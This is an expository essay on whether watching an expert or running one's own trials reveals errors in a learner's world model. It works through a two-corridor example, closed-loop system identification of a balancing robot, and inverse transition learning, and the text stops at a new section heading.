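# Watching an expert versus testing one's own hypotheses: how learners find errors in their world models

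## What watching an expert shows and what a test of one's own shows

Learning from demonstration means learning from someone else's skilled behaviour. Apprentices learn this way, and so do many robots and software agents, which engineers train on recordings of people doing a task well. Learning by trial means acting for oneself and seeing what happens. One can compare the two by the performance they lead to or, more narrowly, by whether they reveal wrong ideas the learner already has about how its surroundings work. Will watching an expert reveal such a mistake, or must the learner try something for itself?

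### The two-corridor world

In a made-up example, a building has two corridors from the entrance to the exit. The left-hand corridor takes 7 steps, and an expert always uses it. A learner believes the right-hand corridor is an open short cut of 4 steps, but a wall blocks it halfway.

However many times the learner watches, the expert reaches the exit after 7 steps, as the learner expected. This doesn't conflict with the learner's belief that the right-hand corridor is a short cut to the exit, because a walk to the left looks the same whether or not there is a wall on the right. The learner might wonder why the expert never takes the short cut. That can be a useful clue to the expert's reasons, but the learner may explain it away as habit. When the learner walks right once, expecting an exit, it meets a wall.

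A *world model* is a learner's internal account of what happens next, given a situation and an action. For example, "the right-hand corridor leads to the exit in 4 steps" is part of a world model. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an overview by laboratories in China and Singapore, describes the classical form as a function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "go left". A *demonstration* is a record of the situations an expert met, the actions it took and usually what followed.

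An *own trial* is an action that the learner takes in the real environment and whose outcome it observes. A *test* is an own trial for which rival world models predict different outcomes. Many own trials are not tests; a learner that walks left, for example, finds out nothing about the wall.

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, simulated both cases with three programs that learned a model of a maze while moving through it and used the model to plan their routes. In one experiment, Sutton closed the short path after 1,000 time steps and opened a longer one. Two of the programs reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps, while the third got almost no more reward. In the other experiment, only a long path existed at first, and after 3,000 steps Sutton opened a short cut without disturbing the old route. Only the program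 with a built-in bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the short cut. A learner that wrongly thinks a path is open has a reason to go there and will find out, but one that wrongly thinks a path is closed has no such reason, so its own trials can miss the error for as long as an expert's would. The program with the bonus got slightly less reward during the first 3,000 steps, when there was nothing new to find.

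Studies also sort learners by where their data come from. An *active learner* learns from data that its own actions produce. A *passive learner* learns only from data that another agent's actions produced. A *yoked learner* is a passive learner that receives exactly the observations a particular active learner produced, usually in the same order. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) describes a simple two-computer setup in which one participant works through a task while another, in a different room, watches an identical display but cannot control it. Some psychologists define "active" more strictly. In *Active Learning* (Ruggeri, 2026), the learner's choices must aim to improve learning, which would exclude a program that acts only to collect rewards.

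### A strong claim and a qualified one

Watching an expert can show a learner where its own model is wrong. Suppose the learner in the two-corridor example also believes that a locked door blocks the left-hand corridor at the fifth step. It predicts each step of the expert's walk before seeing it, so it expects the expert to stop at the door. When the expert walks straight on, the learner finds the error without having moved. Ruggeri credits the psychologist Jean Piaget with the idea that a mismatch between expectation and observation sets off learning, and such a mismatch does not depend on who caused the event.

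The two-corridor world supports a qualified claim, that a demonstration directly reveals only errors about what the expert does and meets. Watching can expose the imagined door because it is on the expert's route, but the wall is off the route, so watching can't expose it directly. A learner may still find such errors by reasoning from the expert's choices, or by generalising from places it has seen to places it has not.

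More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves this for a family of environments with two actions. Yu gives the learner the exact probability distribution that the demonstrations come from, which is as good as an endless supply of them. Any learner with only this information has positive worst-case regret, meaning that its policy does worse than the best policy in at least one of the environments. With one informative intervention on the action, a learner can achieve zero regret. For example, two buildings might have the same corridors, except that only one has the wall, and an expert might go left in both out of habit. A learner that copies the expert wastes 3 steps in the building without the wall, while a learner that prefers the right gets stuck in the other. Because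 the demonstrations are the same in both buildings, the learner can't use them to work out which one it is in, but it can find out by walking to the right once.

### The right action with the wrong expectation

Before it watches anybody, the learner in the example would walk right (an error in its policy) and expects to find an exit there (an error in its world model). Copying the expert corrects only the policy. The learner now goes left and arrives every time, so on an ordinary day it behaves just like a learner that knows about the wall. The difference shows when somebody closes the left-hand corridor or asks for the quickest way out.

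*Imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, is the machine version of such copying: it trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the standard training loss:

loss = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is the expert's action in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. Training raises this probability. The formula doesn't include what happened after the action, so training cannot contradict the learner's expectations about it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to book flights from recordings of successful bookings and never sees the error message that follows an invalid date.

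Adding predictions of the future to the training does not necessarily change this. Some robot systems first predict a future image and then choose the action that goes with it. Yu shows that, with unlimited data and exact training, such a system ends up with the same policy as one that copies actions directly. To compare corridors, a learner has to predict what would happen *if* it went right, rather than what usually happens when the expert is walking.

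Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a good policy and a poor world model in the same released robot system, Cosmos Policy. The system predicts actions, future observations and a value for the prospects of success. The robot succeeded in 98.4% of attempts on one suite of simulated tasks. Xu and colleagues then altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They ran the altered sequences to see which ones failed, and had the model rate them. It rated 79% of 484 verified failures as successes. Its average value was nearly the same for the failing sequences (0.601) as for the successful ones they came from (0.603).

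Further training on these altered sequences and their true outcomes brought the 79% down to 30%, and to 38% on average over four separate training runs. The repair was partial, and the retrained model also mistook more successes for failures (38%, compared with 31% after the same amount of ordinary training). The more accurate world model did not improve the robot's policy, which succeeded in 94.8% of attempts, compared with 96.4%.

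This is good evidence for the qualified claim, but a shortage of failures cannot be the whole explanation. The original training data already included some failed runs, and repeating those runs more often left the figure at 78%. Xu and colleagues point instead to the lack of different actions from the same starting point. If each situation comes with only one action, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data as well as one that uses it.

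The same bias appears well beyond Cosmos Policy. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of world models and found that predicting success for actions that should fail was pervasive. They link this to training sets made up mostly of successful demonstrations, which is plausible, but comparing finished models does not establish the cause. A world model can also predict failures after being fine-tuned only on successes. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. This ability may have come from training before the fine-tuning, and a realistic failure is a correct prediction only if the action really fails.

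### Four differences between watching and testing

The walk to the right differs from the expert's walk to the left in four respects: coverage, fit to the learner's doubts, intervention, and a prediction that could fail. People who praise learning by doing in general terms tend not to separate these, but each needs its own kind of study.

*Coverage* means which situation-action pairs a body of data contains, and how often. Walking right adds a missing pair, whoever does the walking. If the expert had walked into the wall, the watching learner would have seen its own mistake. Experiments with artificial learners isolate coverage best, because the researcher can change the data while keeping the learner and the training procedure fixed. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors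 concentrated in regions that the data rarely visited. Xu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained one model on 140 new failures from the robot's ordinary runs and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same successful examples and the same length of training. The gap between the values for successful and failing actions was 0.014 in the first model and 0.124 in the second. A learner's own trials can therefore add many failures yet teach the model little about the actions in question, though the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

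*Fit* concerns whether somebody chose the data to settle this particular learner's doubts. In an example from Gureckis and Markant, a learner wants to know the height at which a building starts to count as a skyscraper. If it receives randomly chosen, correctly labelled buildings, the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error it will accept. If it can choose which heights to ask about, it can halve the remaining range with each question, so the number of questions grows only with log(1/e). For an error of one part in a thousand of the range, it needs roughly a thousand random examples or ten chosen questions. Asking changes nothing in the world, so the whole saving comes from choosing the questions.

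Researchers usually study fit in people with yoked experiments. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis compared people who selected their observations with yoked participants who saw the same sequence, and found differences that depended on the learner's role and the structure of the problem. The design holds coverage constant but does not completely isolate fit. A yoked participant may be considering different hypotheses from the person who chose the observations, but may also be bored or a moment behind. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to find out what each participant believed beforehand, or choose data to suit a passive learner's doubts.

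Teachers do something like the latter. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) compared people who did a task on a grid of tiles with people who did it to teach somebody else. The teachers visited a greater variety of tiles, including types the learner was unsure about, and retraced their steps more often (1.38 revisits on average, against 0.10). They earned just as much reward. A demonstration meant to teach therefore differs from a record of an expert at work, and the two-corridor world contains only the second.

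*Intervention* means setting a variable by one's own action, which cuts the variable's link to its usual causes. This can matter even when coverage is complete. In a variant of the example, the wall is a shutter that is down on some days, and the expert can see a warning light that the learner cannot. The expert goes right whenever the shutter is up. The learner has records of both corridors, and every record of the right-hand corridor ends at the exit. If the learner chooses for itself when to go right, it may walk into the shutter. This problem is called *confounding*, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, so watching gives a false picture of what the action does.

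Yu lists conditions under which watching gives the same answer as intervening. The recorded outcome of an action must be the one that would follow if somebody deliberately set that action. No hidden factor may link action and outcome once the learner accounts for everything it can see. Every action of interest must sometimes occur in the situation being studied. The original two-corridor world violates the last condition because nobody goes right, and the warning light violates the one about hidden factors. An experiment can isolate the role of intervention by showing two groups the same pairs of events, where one group knows that somebody set the first event on purpose and the other knows that it arose by itself.

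A learner also needs a prediction that could fail. If it walks right without expecting anything, it will bump into the wall but won't discover that it was wrong. People solving unfamiliar puzzles do seem to form expectations and correct them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the players must work out. In 144 records of play, the researchers counted 15 times when a player settled on a false conclusion about how a game worked, and players corrected 11 of them. One player thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white endpoint was enough and took back the earlier explanation. Language models playing the same games corrected 451 of 593 false conclusions, though that count covers only successful runs. Nobody in the study learned by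 watching, so it doesn't show whether a demonstration would have worked as well. A cleaner experiment would be to show two groups of passive learners the same demonstrations and ask only one group to predict each step.

A failed prediction does not guarantee a better model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) found that reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) tended to keep relying on the rules they had first learned, even when they recognised that new observations contradicted those rules.

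## How a wrong world model can fit every demonstration

Even a perfect reasoner can keep its mistaken belief about the right-hand corridor after watching the expert's walks to the left, and a few lines of probability theory are enough to explain why.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

Suppose a learner is undecided between two world models, M₁ and M₂. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability that it gives to what the learner actually saw. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

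odds of M₁ against M₂ after watching = odds before watching × (likelihood of M₁ ÷ likelihood of M₂)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. To work it out for a demonstration, the learner multiplies two factors for each step:

π(aₜ | sₜ) × P₁(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the expert takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that M₁ and M₂ assign to what happened next. If the learner would expect the same behaviour from the expert in both worlds, the π terms cancel and only the fractions P₁/P₂ remain. If the two models also assign the same probabilities to what follows every situation-action pair the expert visits, each fraction is 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. Even a thousand demonstrations would then leave the learner's odds between the models unchanged.

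In the two-corridor world, M₁ could be "the right-hand corridor is open" and M₂ could be "a wall blocks it". Suppose the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the corridor is open. After a thousand walks to the left, the odds are still 9 to 1. The learner then walks right and cannot get through. If the learner allows a 1% chance that something temporarily blocks an open corridor, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 to 1. The odds fall to 9 to 100, and the probability that the corridor is open drops from 90% to about 8%.

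This is the sharpest form of the qualified claim, and it holds only if the two models give exactly the same probabilities for everything on the expert's route. If they differ even slightly on something, such as whether the exit door sticks, the ratio changes a little with every walk. After enough walks the learner can tell the models apart, contrary to the strong claim. The qualified claim also depends on the proviso about the expert's behaviour, because a learner that thinks an expert would use an open short cut can count each walk to the left as evidence of a wall.

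### A perfect fit and a fall

The problem can arise in places the expert never goes, such as the corridors, and also in situations the expert meets all the time but always responds to in the same way.

Consider a much simplified balancing robot. Let x be its lean from upright, u the corrective push, and x' the lean one step later. The true system is:

x' = 1.2x + 1.0u

Without a push, the lean x grows by 20% at each step. The expert always applies the push u = −0.7x, so the lean becomes 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x and halves each time. Engineers call the factor 0.7 the *gain*.

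The learner knows that the system has the form x' = ax + bu, but it doesn't know a (what the lean does by itself) or b (how strongly the robot responds to a push). While the expert is in charge, any such model predicts x' = (a − 0.7b)x. The learner sees x' = 0.5x, so it can rule out every model except those with:

a = 0.5 + 0.7b

Watching the expert has narrowed the possible models from a plane to a line, but every model on that line fits every demonstration perfectly.

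Suppose the learner settles on b = 0.2 and a = 0.64. It believes that the robot would slowly right itself without a push and that pushes have a fifth of their true effect. To bring the lean to zero in one step, it needs 0.64x + 0.2u = 0, so it computes a gain of 0.64/0.2 = 3.2. From x = 1, it pushes with u = −3.2 and expects the robot to end upright. The lean actually becomes 1.2 − 3.2 = −2. If the learner keeps using this gain, the lean goes to 4, then −8, and the robot falls over.

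Other models on the line lead to different results when the learner pursues the same aim:

| b | a | Predicted x' under the expert | Learner's own gain (a/b) | Predicted x' under that gain | Actual x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5x | 3.2 | 0 | −2x |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5x | 1.7 | 0 | −0.5x |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5x | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5x | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25x |

A wrong model can still produce a good policy. With b = 2.0, the learner's model of the robot is badly wrong, yet the learner steadies the robot faster than the expert. But in all three cases where the model is wrong, the learner's prediction is wrong at the first step.

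Combined with the demonstrations, that one failure is enough to correct the model. The trial with a gain of 3.2 shows that a − 3.2b = −2, and the demonstrations showed that a − 0.7b = 0.5. Subtracting gives 2.5b = 2.5, so b = 1.0 and a = 1.2. The trial alone would leave a whole line of possible models, as the demonstrations did. Repeating it with the same gain would add nothing, because the likelihood argument applies to a learner's own fixed gain as much as to an expert's.

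There is a simple formula for how far a learner on the line will be out. If the action differs from the expert's by an amount d, so that u = −0.7x + d, then:

actual x' − predicted x' = (1 − b)d

The difference is zero if b is right or if d is zero. A learner that copies the gain of 0.7 exactly will therefore always predict correctly, whatever value of b it believes in. Any departure from that gain exposes any error in b. In this noise-free example, even a gain of 0.8 would reveal the error without pushing the robot over. From x = 1, the learner with b = 0.2 predicts 0.48 and gets 0.40.

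The learner can also fail if, like the expert, it doesn't try to remove the whole lean in one step. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.56x² + u², which discourages both leaning and pushing. The expert's gain of 0.7 is then the best possible. A learner that believes b = 0.2 and minimises the same penalty arrives at a gain of about 0.11. It hardly pushes because it expects the robot to right itself, so the lean grows by almost 9% per step and more than doubles in ten steps.

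### What engineers found in the 1970s

*System identification* is the branch of engineering that builds models of processes from records of their inputs and outputs. The process often already has a regulator, a device that measures the output and sets the input accordingly, just as the expert sets the push according to the lean. Engineers call this identification in *closed loop*, because the output feeds back into the input. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) lists safety and production among the reasons for working this way, since they often rule out removing the regulator. In economic and biological systems, the feedback may be part of the system itself.

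Gustavsson and colleagues describe the general form of the balancing problem. In the notation used here, if the expert's gain is k, the estimates a + kγ and b + γ fit the data equally well for any number γ. (The learner that fell over had γ = −0.8.) They add that knowing the expert's gain doesn't help. The learner in the example could already work out the gain of 0.7 from the demonstrations, but that only narrowed its estimates to a line of pairs that all fit equally well.

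Spectral analysis, which compares the input and output frequency by frequency, can do even worse by returning the inverse of the feedback rule instead of a model of the process. For the robot, that inverse would be x = −u/0.7. The equation holds throughout the demonstrations because it describes the expert's behavior, but it would fail as soon as anyone else took over.

A perfect fit also doesn't show that the demonstrations were informative enough to identify the right model. Whether closed-loop records determine a process can depend on its true order, roughly how many past inputs and outputs affect the next output. Gustavsson and colleagues, crediting Bohlin, explain that an engineer cannot in general check this afterwards from the same records. They construct an infinite family of processes that all produce the same relation between input and output under a given regulator.

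The number of hidden errors grows with the size of the system. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) studies linear systems with random disturbances and costs like the one above. It uses *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely unknowns can be estimated from data. A combination of unknowns is hidden if it has zero Fisher information, meaning that small changes in it leave the data looking the same. A linear model with n state variables and m controls has n² + nm unknowns, and watching the optimal policy leaves nm independent combinations of them hidden. The robot has two unknowns and one hidden combination, while a system with 21 state variables and 4 controls has 525 unknowns and 84 hidden combinations. In almost all systems of this kind, the hidden combinations also affect which policy is best.

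Ziemann and Sandberg credit Lin and colleagues (1985) and Polderman (1986) with observing that optimal feedback makes a poor experiment. But Gevers and Ljung (1986) found that when the goal is to keep the output as steady as possible, the best experiment uses the controller that achieves this. The problem therefore arises when the situation completely determines the action and, in that system, this leaves something important undetermined. Feedback and skill do not cause it on their own.

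### Adding small variations

The usual fix is to add variation to the actions that doesn't depend on the situation. If the expert adds a small random push d to each correction, the robot's lean becomes 0.5x + d, while the learner with b = 0.2 predicts 0.5x + 0.2d. The learner sees that each extra push has five times the effect it predicted, so it can correct its model without controlling the robot itself.

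Natural disturbances cannot replace these pushes. A gust of wind changes the lean, but the expert changes its push in proportion, so u is still −0.7x. Even if the demonstrations covered every lean, they would contain only one action for each.

Engineers call a suitable extra signal *persistently exciting*. A signal is persistently exciting of order m if no fixed linear relation holds among m successive values throughout the record. Independent random pushes meet this condition at every order, but a constant push does not meet it at order 2, because each value equals the one before it. Higher orders matter for processes with a longer memory, because the learner has to separate the effect of the latest push from those of earlier ones.

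Gustavsson and colleagues prove that an engineer can identify a linear process under any linear feedback if each input receives its own independent, persistently exciting signal. They assume that the loop is stable and contains some delay, and that the set of models includes the true process. Under these conditions, the engineer can analyse the records as though there had been no feedback.

Switching between regulators also works. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) shows that, for a system like the robot, exactly one model fits the data if and only if the two regulators' gains differ. The learner's failed trial was in effect such a switch, with the gain changing from 0.7 to 3.2. Systems with more inputs than outputs need more regulators. A process with two inputs and one output needs at least three, according to the formula of Gustavsson and colleagues.

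The variations can be small, but the learner then has to watch for longer. Suppose random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 act on the robot, and the expert's extra pushes have a standard deviation of 0.05. After n steps, the standard error of the learner's estimate of b is roughly:

0.1 / (0.05 × √n) = 2/√n

With the extra pushes, the standard error falls to 0.1 after about 400 steps and to 0.04 after 2,500. The pushes also raise the variance of the lean by a quarter. For a learner that already knows how the robot moves under the expert, the trial with a gain of 3.2 gives a standard error of 0.04 in a single step, because that action differs from the expert's by 2.5. That step also doubles the lean and reverses its direction. A learner can run a short, rough test or a long, gentle one, but if it never departs from the expert's actions, no number of steps is enough.

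A learner can also run tests without giving up good control. Gustavsson and colleagues suggest steadying the process as much as possible, then adding random inputs until the output varies as much as the operator can tolerate. With the expert's gain of 0.7, disturbances of variance 1 give the robot's lean a variance of 1.33. A gain of 1.2 would keep that variance at 1, so the learner could add test pushes of variance 0.33 without making the robot sway more than it does under the expert. But Gustavsson and colleagues acknowledge that finding the steadiest controller requires nearly the same knowledge as the experiment is supposed to provide.

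Variation also does not guarantee a correct model. A regulator reacts to past disturbances, so the inputs it chooses are correlated with them, and a learner with a wrong model of the disturbances may attribute their effects to the inputs. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* gives an example with 10,000 samples from a controlled process whose target kept changing. Even with this much data, a model with the right structure for the process but too simple a description of the disturbances gave a biased estimate. A model that described the disturbances adequately gave an accurate one.

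The calculations for the robot also assume that some linear model is exactly right. A helicopter is more complicated, and a simple model that suits one manoeuvre may be poor for another. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) tried to learn helicopter control in a simulator with 21 state variables and 4 controls. They collected data from three sources: an expert controller, the same controller with small random variations in its actions, and points scattered around the desired flight path. They fitted models to a fixed kind of data in two hovering tests, one with a delay in the controls and one without. In each test, only one of the three sources led to good control. No single source, including the expert with added variation, made this method reliable.

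Ross and Bagnell explain why planning can make such a model's weaknesses worse. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may predict much better results from going there than the learner would actually get. A planner that looks for the best route may then choose that region, much as the learner with two corridors may choose the imaginary short cut. They propose to keep collecting data with the learner's current policy as well.

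### When watching is enough

The likelihood argument fails if the expert's actions vary enough, even unintentionally, to separate the remaining models. Suppose the expert turns right by mistake on one walk in a hundred. A learner that watches 300 walks has a 95% chance of seeing the expert meet the wall at least once. If the expert turns right on every second walk, five walks give about the same chance.

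Slow reactions can help too. Suppose the expert balancing the robot responds to the previous lean instead of the present one, so that its push is −0.7 times the lean one step earlier. The learner then sees:

next lean = a × present lean − 0.7b × previous lean

The same present lean now occurs with different pushes, so the learner can estimate a and b separately. In this respect, the learner gains more from an expert who reacts late than from one who reacts immediately. The method works only if the learner knows that the previous lean has no direct effect, because otherwise it cannot tell that effect from the effect of the delayed push.

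Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derive exact conditions for identifying a process with one input and one output, a fixed linear regulator and no extra signal. As Gustavsson and colleagues restate the result, identifiability depends on the process's delay and on how complex the regulator is relative to the process. Such conditions can be hard to meet in practice. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, report that earlier work could use industrial records without a varying target only if the delays were long enough or the sampling was fast enough.

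Watching can also be enough if the learner already knows something that rules out the other models. If it knows that a = 1.2, perhaps from seeing the robot tip over with the motor off, then b must be 1.0, because a = 0.5 + 0.7b. Likewise, a learner that knows the two corridors are mirror images can learn about the right-hand one by watching someone use the left.

Even correct background knowledge is not always enough. If the expert's gain were zero, it would never push, and the learner could not work out b even if it knew a. With several controls, a learner that knows how the system moves by itself can work out what each control does only if the expert uses them independently enough. False background knowledge is worse than none, because a learner that wrongly takes a to be 0.64 will calculate b = 0.2, find that it fits every demonstration, and have no more reason to doubt it than if it were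 right.

Some errors survive every demonstration and do no harm. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, gives an example with two quantities to keep small, x₁ and x₂, besides the size of the push u. Apart from random disturbances, they follow these equations:

x₁' = 0.6x₁ + u

x₂' = s(0.3x₁ + u)

The number s is unknown. The best policy, u = −0.3x₁, makes the bracket zero, so nobody can find out s by watching it. The policy is best for every value of s, so an error in s would matter only if the task changed. A different push would reveal s by disturbing x₂, but knowing s would not help the learner with this task.

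In a second example from Liu, the unknown s appears in the equation for x₁ instead:

x₁' = (0.6 + 0.3s)x₁ + (1 + s)u

Under u = −0.3x₁, this too gives x₁' = 0.3x₁ for every s. But here the best gain changes with s, so a learner needs to know s to find the best policy. Liu proves that whether the best gain depends on s determines how fast the unavoidable loss from learning grows near a known starting model.

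Liu shows that a linear system allows harmless errors of this kind only if, without control, some non-zero state falls to zero in a single step, as x₂ does in the first example. The balancing robot has no such state, because every lean grows by 20% if nobody pushes. With the cost of 0.56x² + u², b = 1.0 is the only value on the learner's line for which the best gain is 0.7. A learner with any other value that plans for itself will therefore act differently from the expert and unintentionally test its model. Planning does not lead to such a test in every system. In Sutton's maze, the programs without a bonus for neglected actions kept to the old route after a short cut had opened.

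## What an expert's choices reveal and what they hide

A learner watching an expert cannot tell apart two world models that agree about everything on the expert's route if it expects the expert to act the same way in both worlds. But people often expect the expert to act differently. For example, someone who sees a local walk past an apparent short cut will suspect that something is wrong with the short cut.

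### Choices as evidence

Suppose the learner in the two-corridor world knows that the expert takes the better route 90% of the time. If a wall blocks the right-hand corridor, the expert goes left 90% of the time. If the corridor is open, the expert goes left only by mistake, 10% of the time. Each walk to the left favours "blocked" by 9 to 1. A learner that starts at 9 to 1 for "open" is at even odds after one such walk and at 9 to 1 for "blocked" after two. It has found a mistake in its belief about a corridor that nobody entered, so the strong claim fails even for places the expert never visits.

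The balancing robot's movements alone left the learner with a line of possible models. A learner who also knows that the expert minimises the penalty 0.56x² + u² can find the true model without making any pushes, because it is the only model on that line that fits the expert's gain of 0.7.

### Inverse transition learning

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Their learner has records of a near-optimal expert and knows the reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation. It doesn't know the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of what follows each action. For any guess at the dynamics, it can calculate an action's *value*: the total reward it should expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The expert's choices rule out guesses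 through two constraints:

- In each recorded situation, every action the expert took must have a value at least ε higher than every action it did not take.
- Actions that the expert took in the same situation must have values within ε of one another.

ε measures how far from perfect the expert may be. In the two-corridor world, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and later rewards are not discounted. Going left is worth −7. With ε = 1, going right must be worth −8 or less, which rules out an open short cut of 4 steps. A wall or a winding corridor of 9 steps would satisfy the constraint, so the learner can infer from the expert's choice that the right-hand route is worse, but not why.

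Many dynamics usually satisfy the constraints. One version of the method picks the dynamics closest to the recorded frequencies. The Bayesian version draws many samples from the dynamics that remain possible, and their spread shows what the learner still doesn't know. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023) drew samples that fitted the frequencies and threw away those that broke the constraints. The later work found that this discards nearly every sample, and replaced it with a sampler that bounces off the edge of the permitted region.

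Benac and colleagues tested both versions on a grid of 25 squares, where moves sometimes slip, and on ten randomly generated worlds with 15 situations each. They then changed the rewards so that the best actions included some the expert had never taken. The table gives the share of situations in which the learned dynamics led to a near-optimal action.

| Task | Frequencies only | Constraints, one model | Constraints, Bayesian |
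|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, original rewards | 37% | 65% | 78% |
| Grid, changed rewards | 39% | 51% | 64% |
| Random worlds, original rewards | 43% | 76% | 75% |
| Random worlds, changed rewards | 46% | 50% | 38% |

The expert's choices clearly helped with the original task. When the rewards changed, which is a harder test of a world model, the benefit shrank on the grid and almost vanished in the random worlds. In the random worlds, the Bayesian version did worse than frequencies alone. The learned dynamics also remained far from the true ones. Compared with frequencies alone, the single constrained model reduced the total error in the transition probabilities by only 3% on the grid and 8% in the random worlds. Much of the gain was therefore in the policy.

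A third test used hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The constrained model led to a near-optimal treatment in 100% of situations, against 52% for frequencies alone. The constraints require the model to prefer treatments that the clinicians gave, which makes this result less impressive, and records alone can't show whether patients would have done better with the model's treatments. In one condition for which clinicians never prescribed intravenous treatment, the model's predictions of its effects stayed close to uniform. This seems right to me, because the clinicians' choice suggests that something else was better but gives little information about what the treatment would have done.

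The method also treats any action missing from a recorded situation as a bad one. This was safe in the simulations because Benac and colleagues included every near-optimal action for each situation they covered. But a hospital's records might lack a good treatment because it was new or out of stock. The method also assumes that the reward is known. Benac and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a test on 20 sets of grid data. Learning the reward along with the dynamics worked about as well, but the learner had a good hint because its initial guess already put a reward of 10 at the goal.

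The Bayesian version can help a learner notice hidden errors, because the learner tended to perform worse when its sampled models disagreed about what to do. Such disagreement can be a sign that the expert's choices did not give the learner enough information and that it needs to run a test.

### Experts with many goals

An expert who pursues one goal makes few informative comparisons, but the choices of an expert who can pursue many goals may reveal nearly everything about how the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for environments with finitely many situations, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities.

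Their proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and a learner wants to infer this rate from an expert's choices. The learner offers the expert two targets for the next ten pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The expert's first action shows which target it has chosen. For k = 2, "more than 2" is more likely (62%), and for k = 3, "at most 3" is more likely (65%). A competent expert therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 2 to 3, and the learner can infer that the probability is near 3 in 10.

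Longer goals give finer estimates. If p is the true probability, n is the largest number of sub-goals the expert can handle in sequence, and δ is its greatest shortfall from the best possible success rate, then:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to experts that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. Richens and colleagues also show that the expert must plan ahead, because optimal choices about only the next outcome put no useful limit on any single transition probability.

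This is the clearest refutation of the strong claim, but the learner needs more than a recording because it has to set the expert's goals. That is closer to questioning an expert than to watching one. The expert must also succeed in the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that if the expert merely acts consistently with its own world model, the procedure recovers that model, including any mistakes.

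### Habit, ignorance and other goals

Suppose the learner in the two-corridor world allows a 50% chance that the expert goes left purely from habit. Otherwise, as before, the expert takes the better route 90% of the time. After n walks to the left, the evidence favours "blocked" over "open" by:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ)

Two walks give a ratio of only 1.8, which lowers the odds for "open" from 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1. After 50 walks, the ratio is almost exactly 1 again, so the odds return to 9 to 1. Even if there were a wall, an expert who chose afresh each time would probably have gone right by mistake at least once in 50 walks. Never doing so suggests that the expert is following a habit, which provides no evidence about the wall.

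An expert can also mislead a learner by being wrong about the world. An expert who wrongly believes that there is a wall on the right will go left just as reliably as one who has seen it. The learner can then adopt the expert's mistake, thinking they have learned something true. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for recovering such beliefs by finding the world model under which a person's actions would be close to the best available. When twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, the recovered model explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

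Reddy and colleagues also found that several world models could explain the same actions equally well. If the learner sees only one task, it can explain anything a person does by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Demonstrations of several tasks help rule out such explanations. In practice, the method also requires knowing what the person is trying to achieve.

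A mistake about the expert's goals can be just as damaging, as the balancing robot shows. Let the penalty be qx² + u², so that q measures how much the expert minds leaning. A learner that reasons from the expert's gain of 0.7 will conclude that:

b = 1.05 / (q + 0.49)

The true q is 0.56, which gives b = 1.0. A learner that assumes q is 1.61 infers b = 0.5 and a = 0.85. This wrong model fits every demonstration and also seems to explain why the expert acts that way, so the learner becomes more confident in it.

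### When the expert knows more than the watcher

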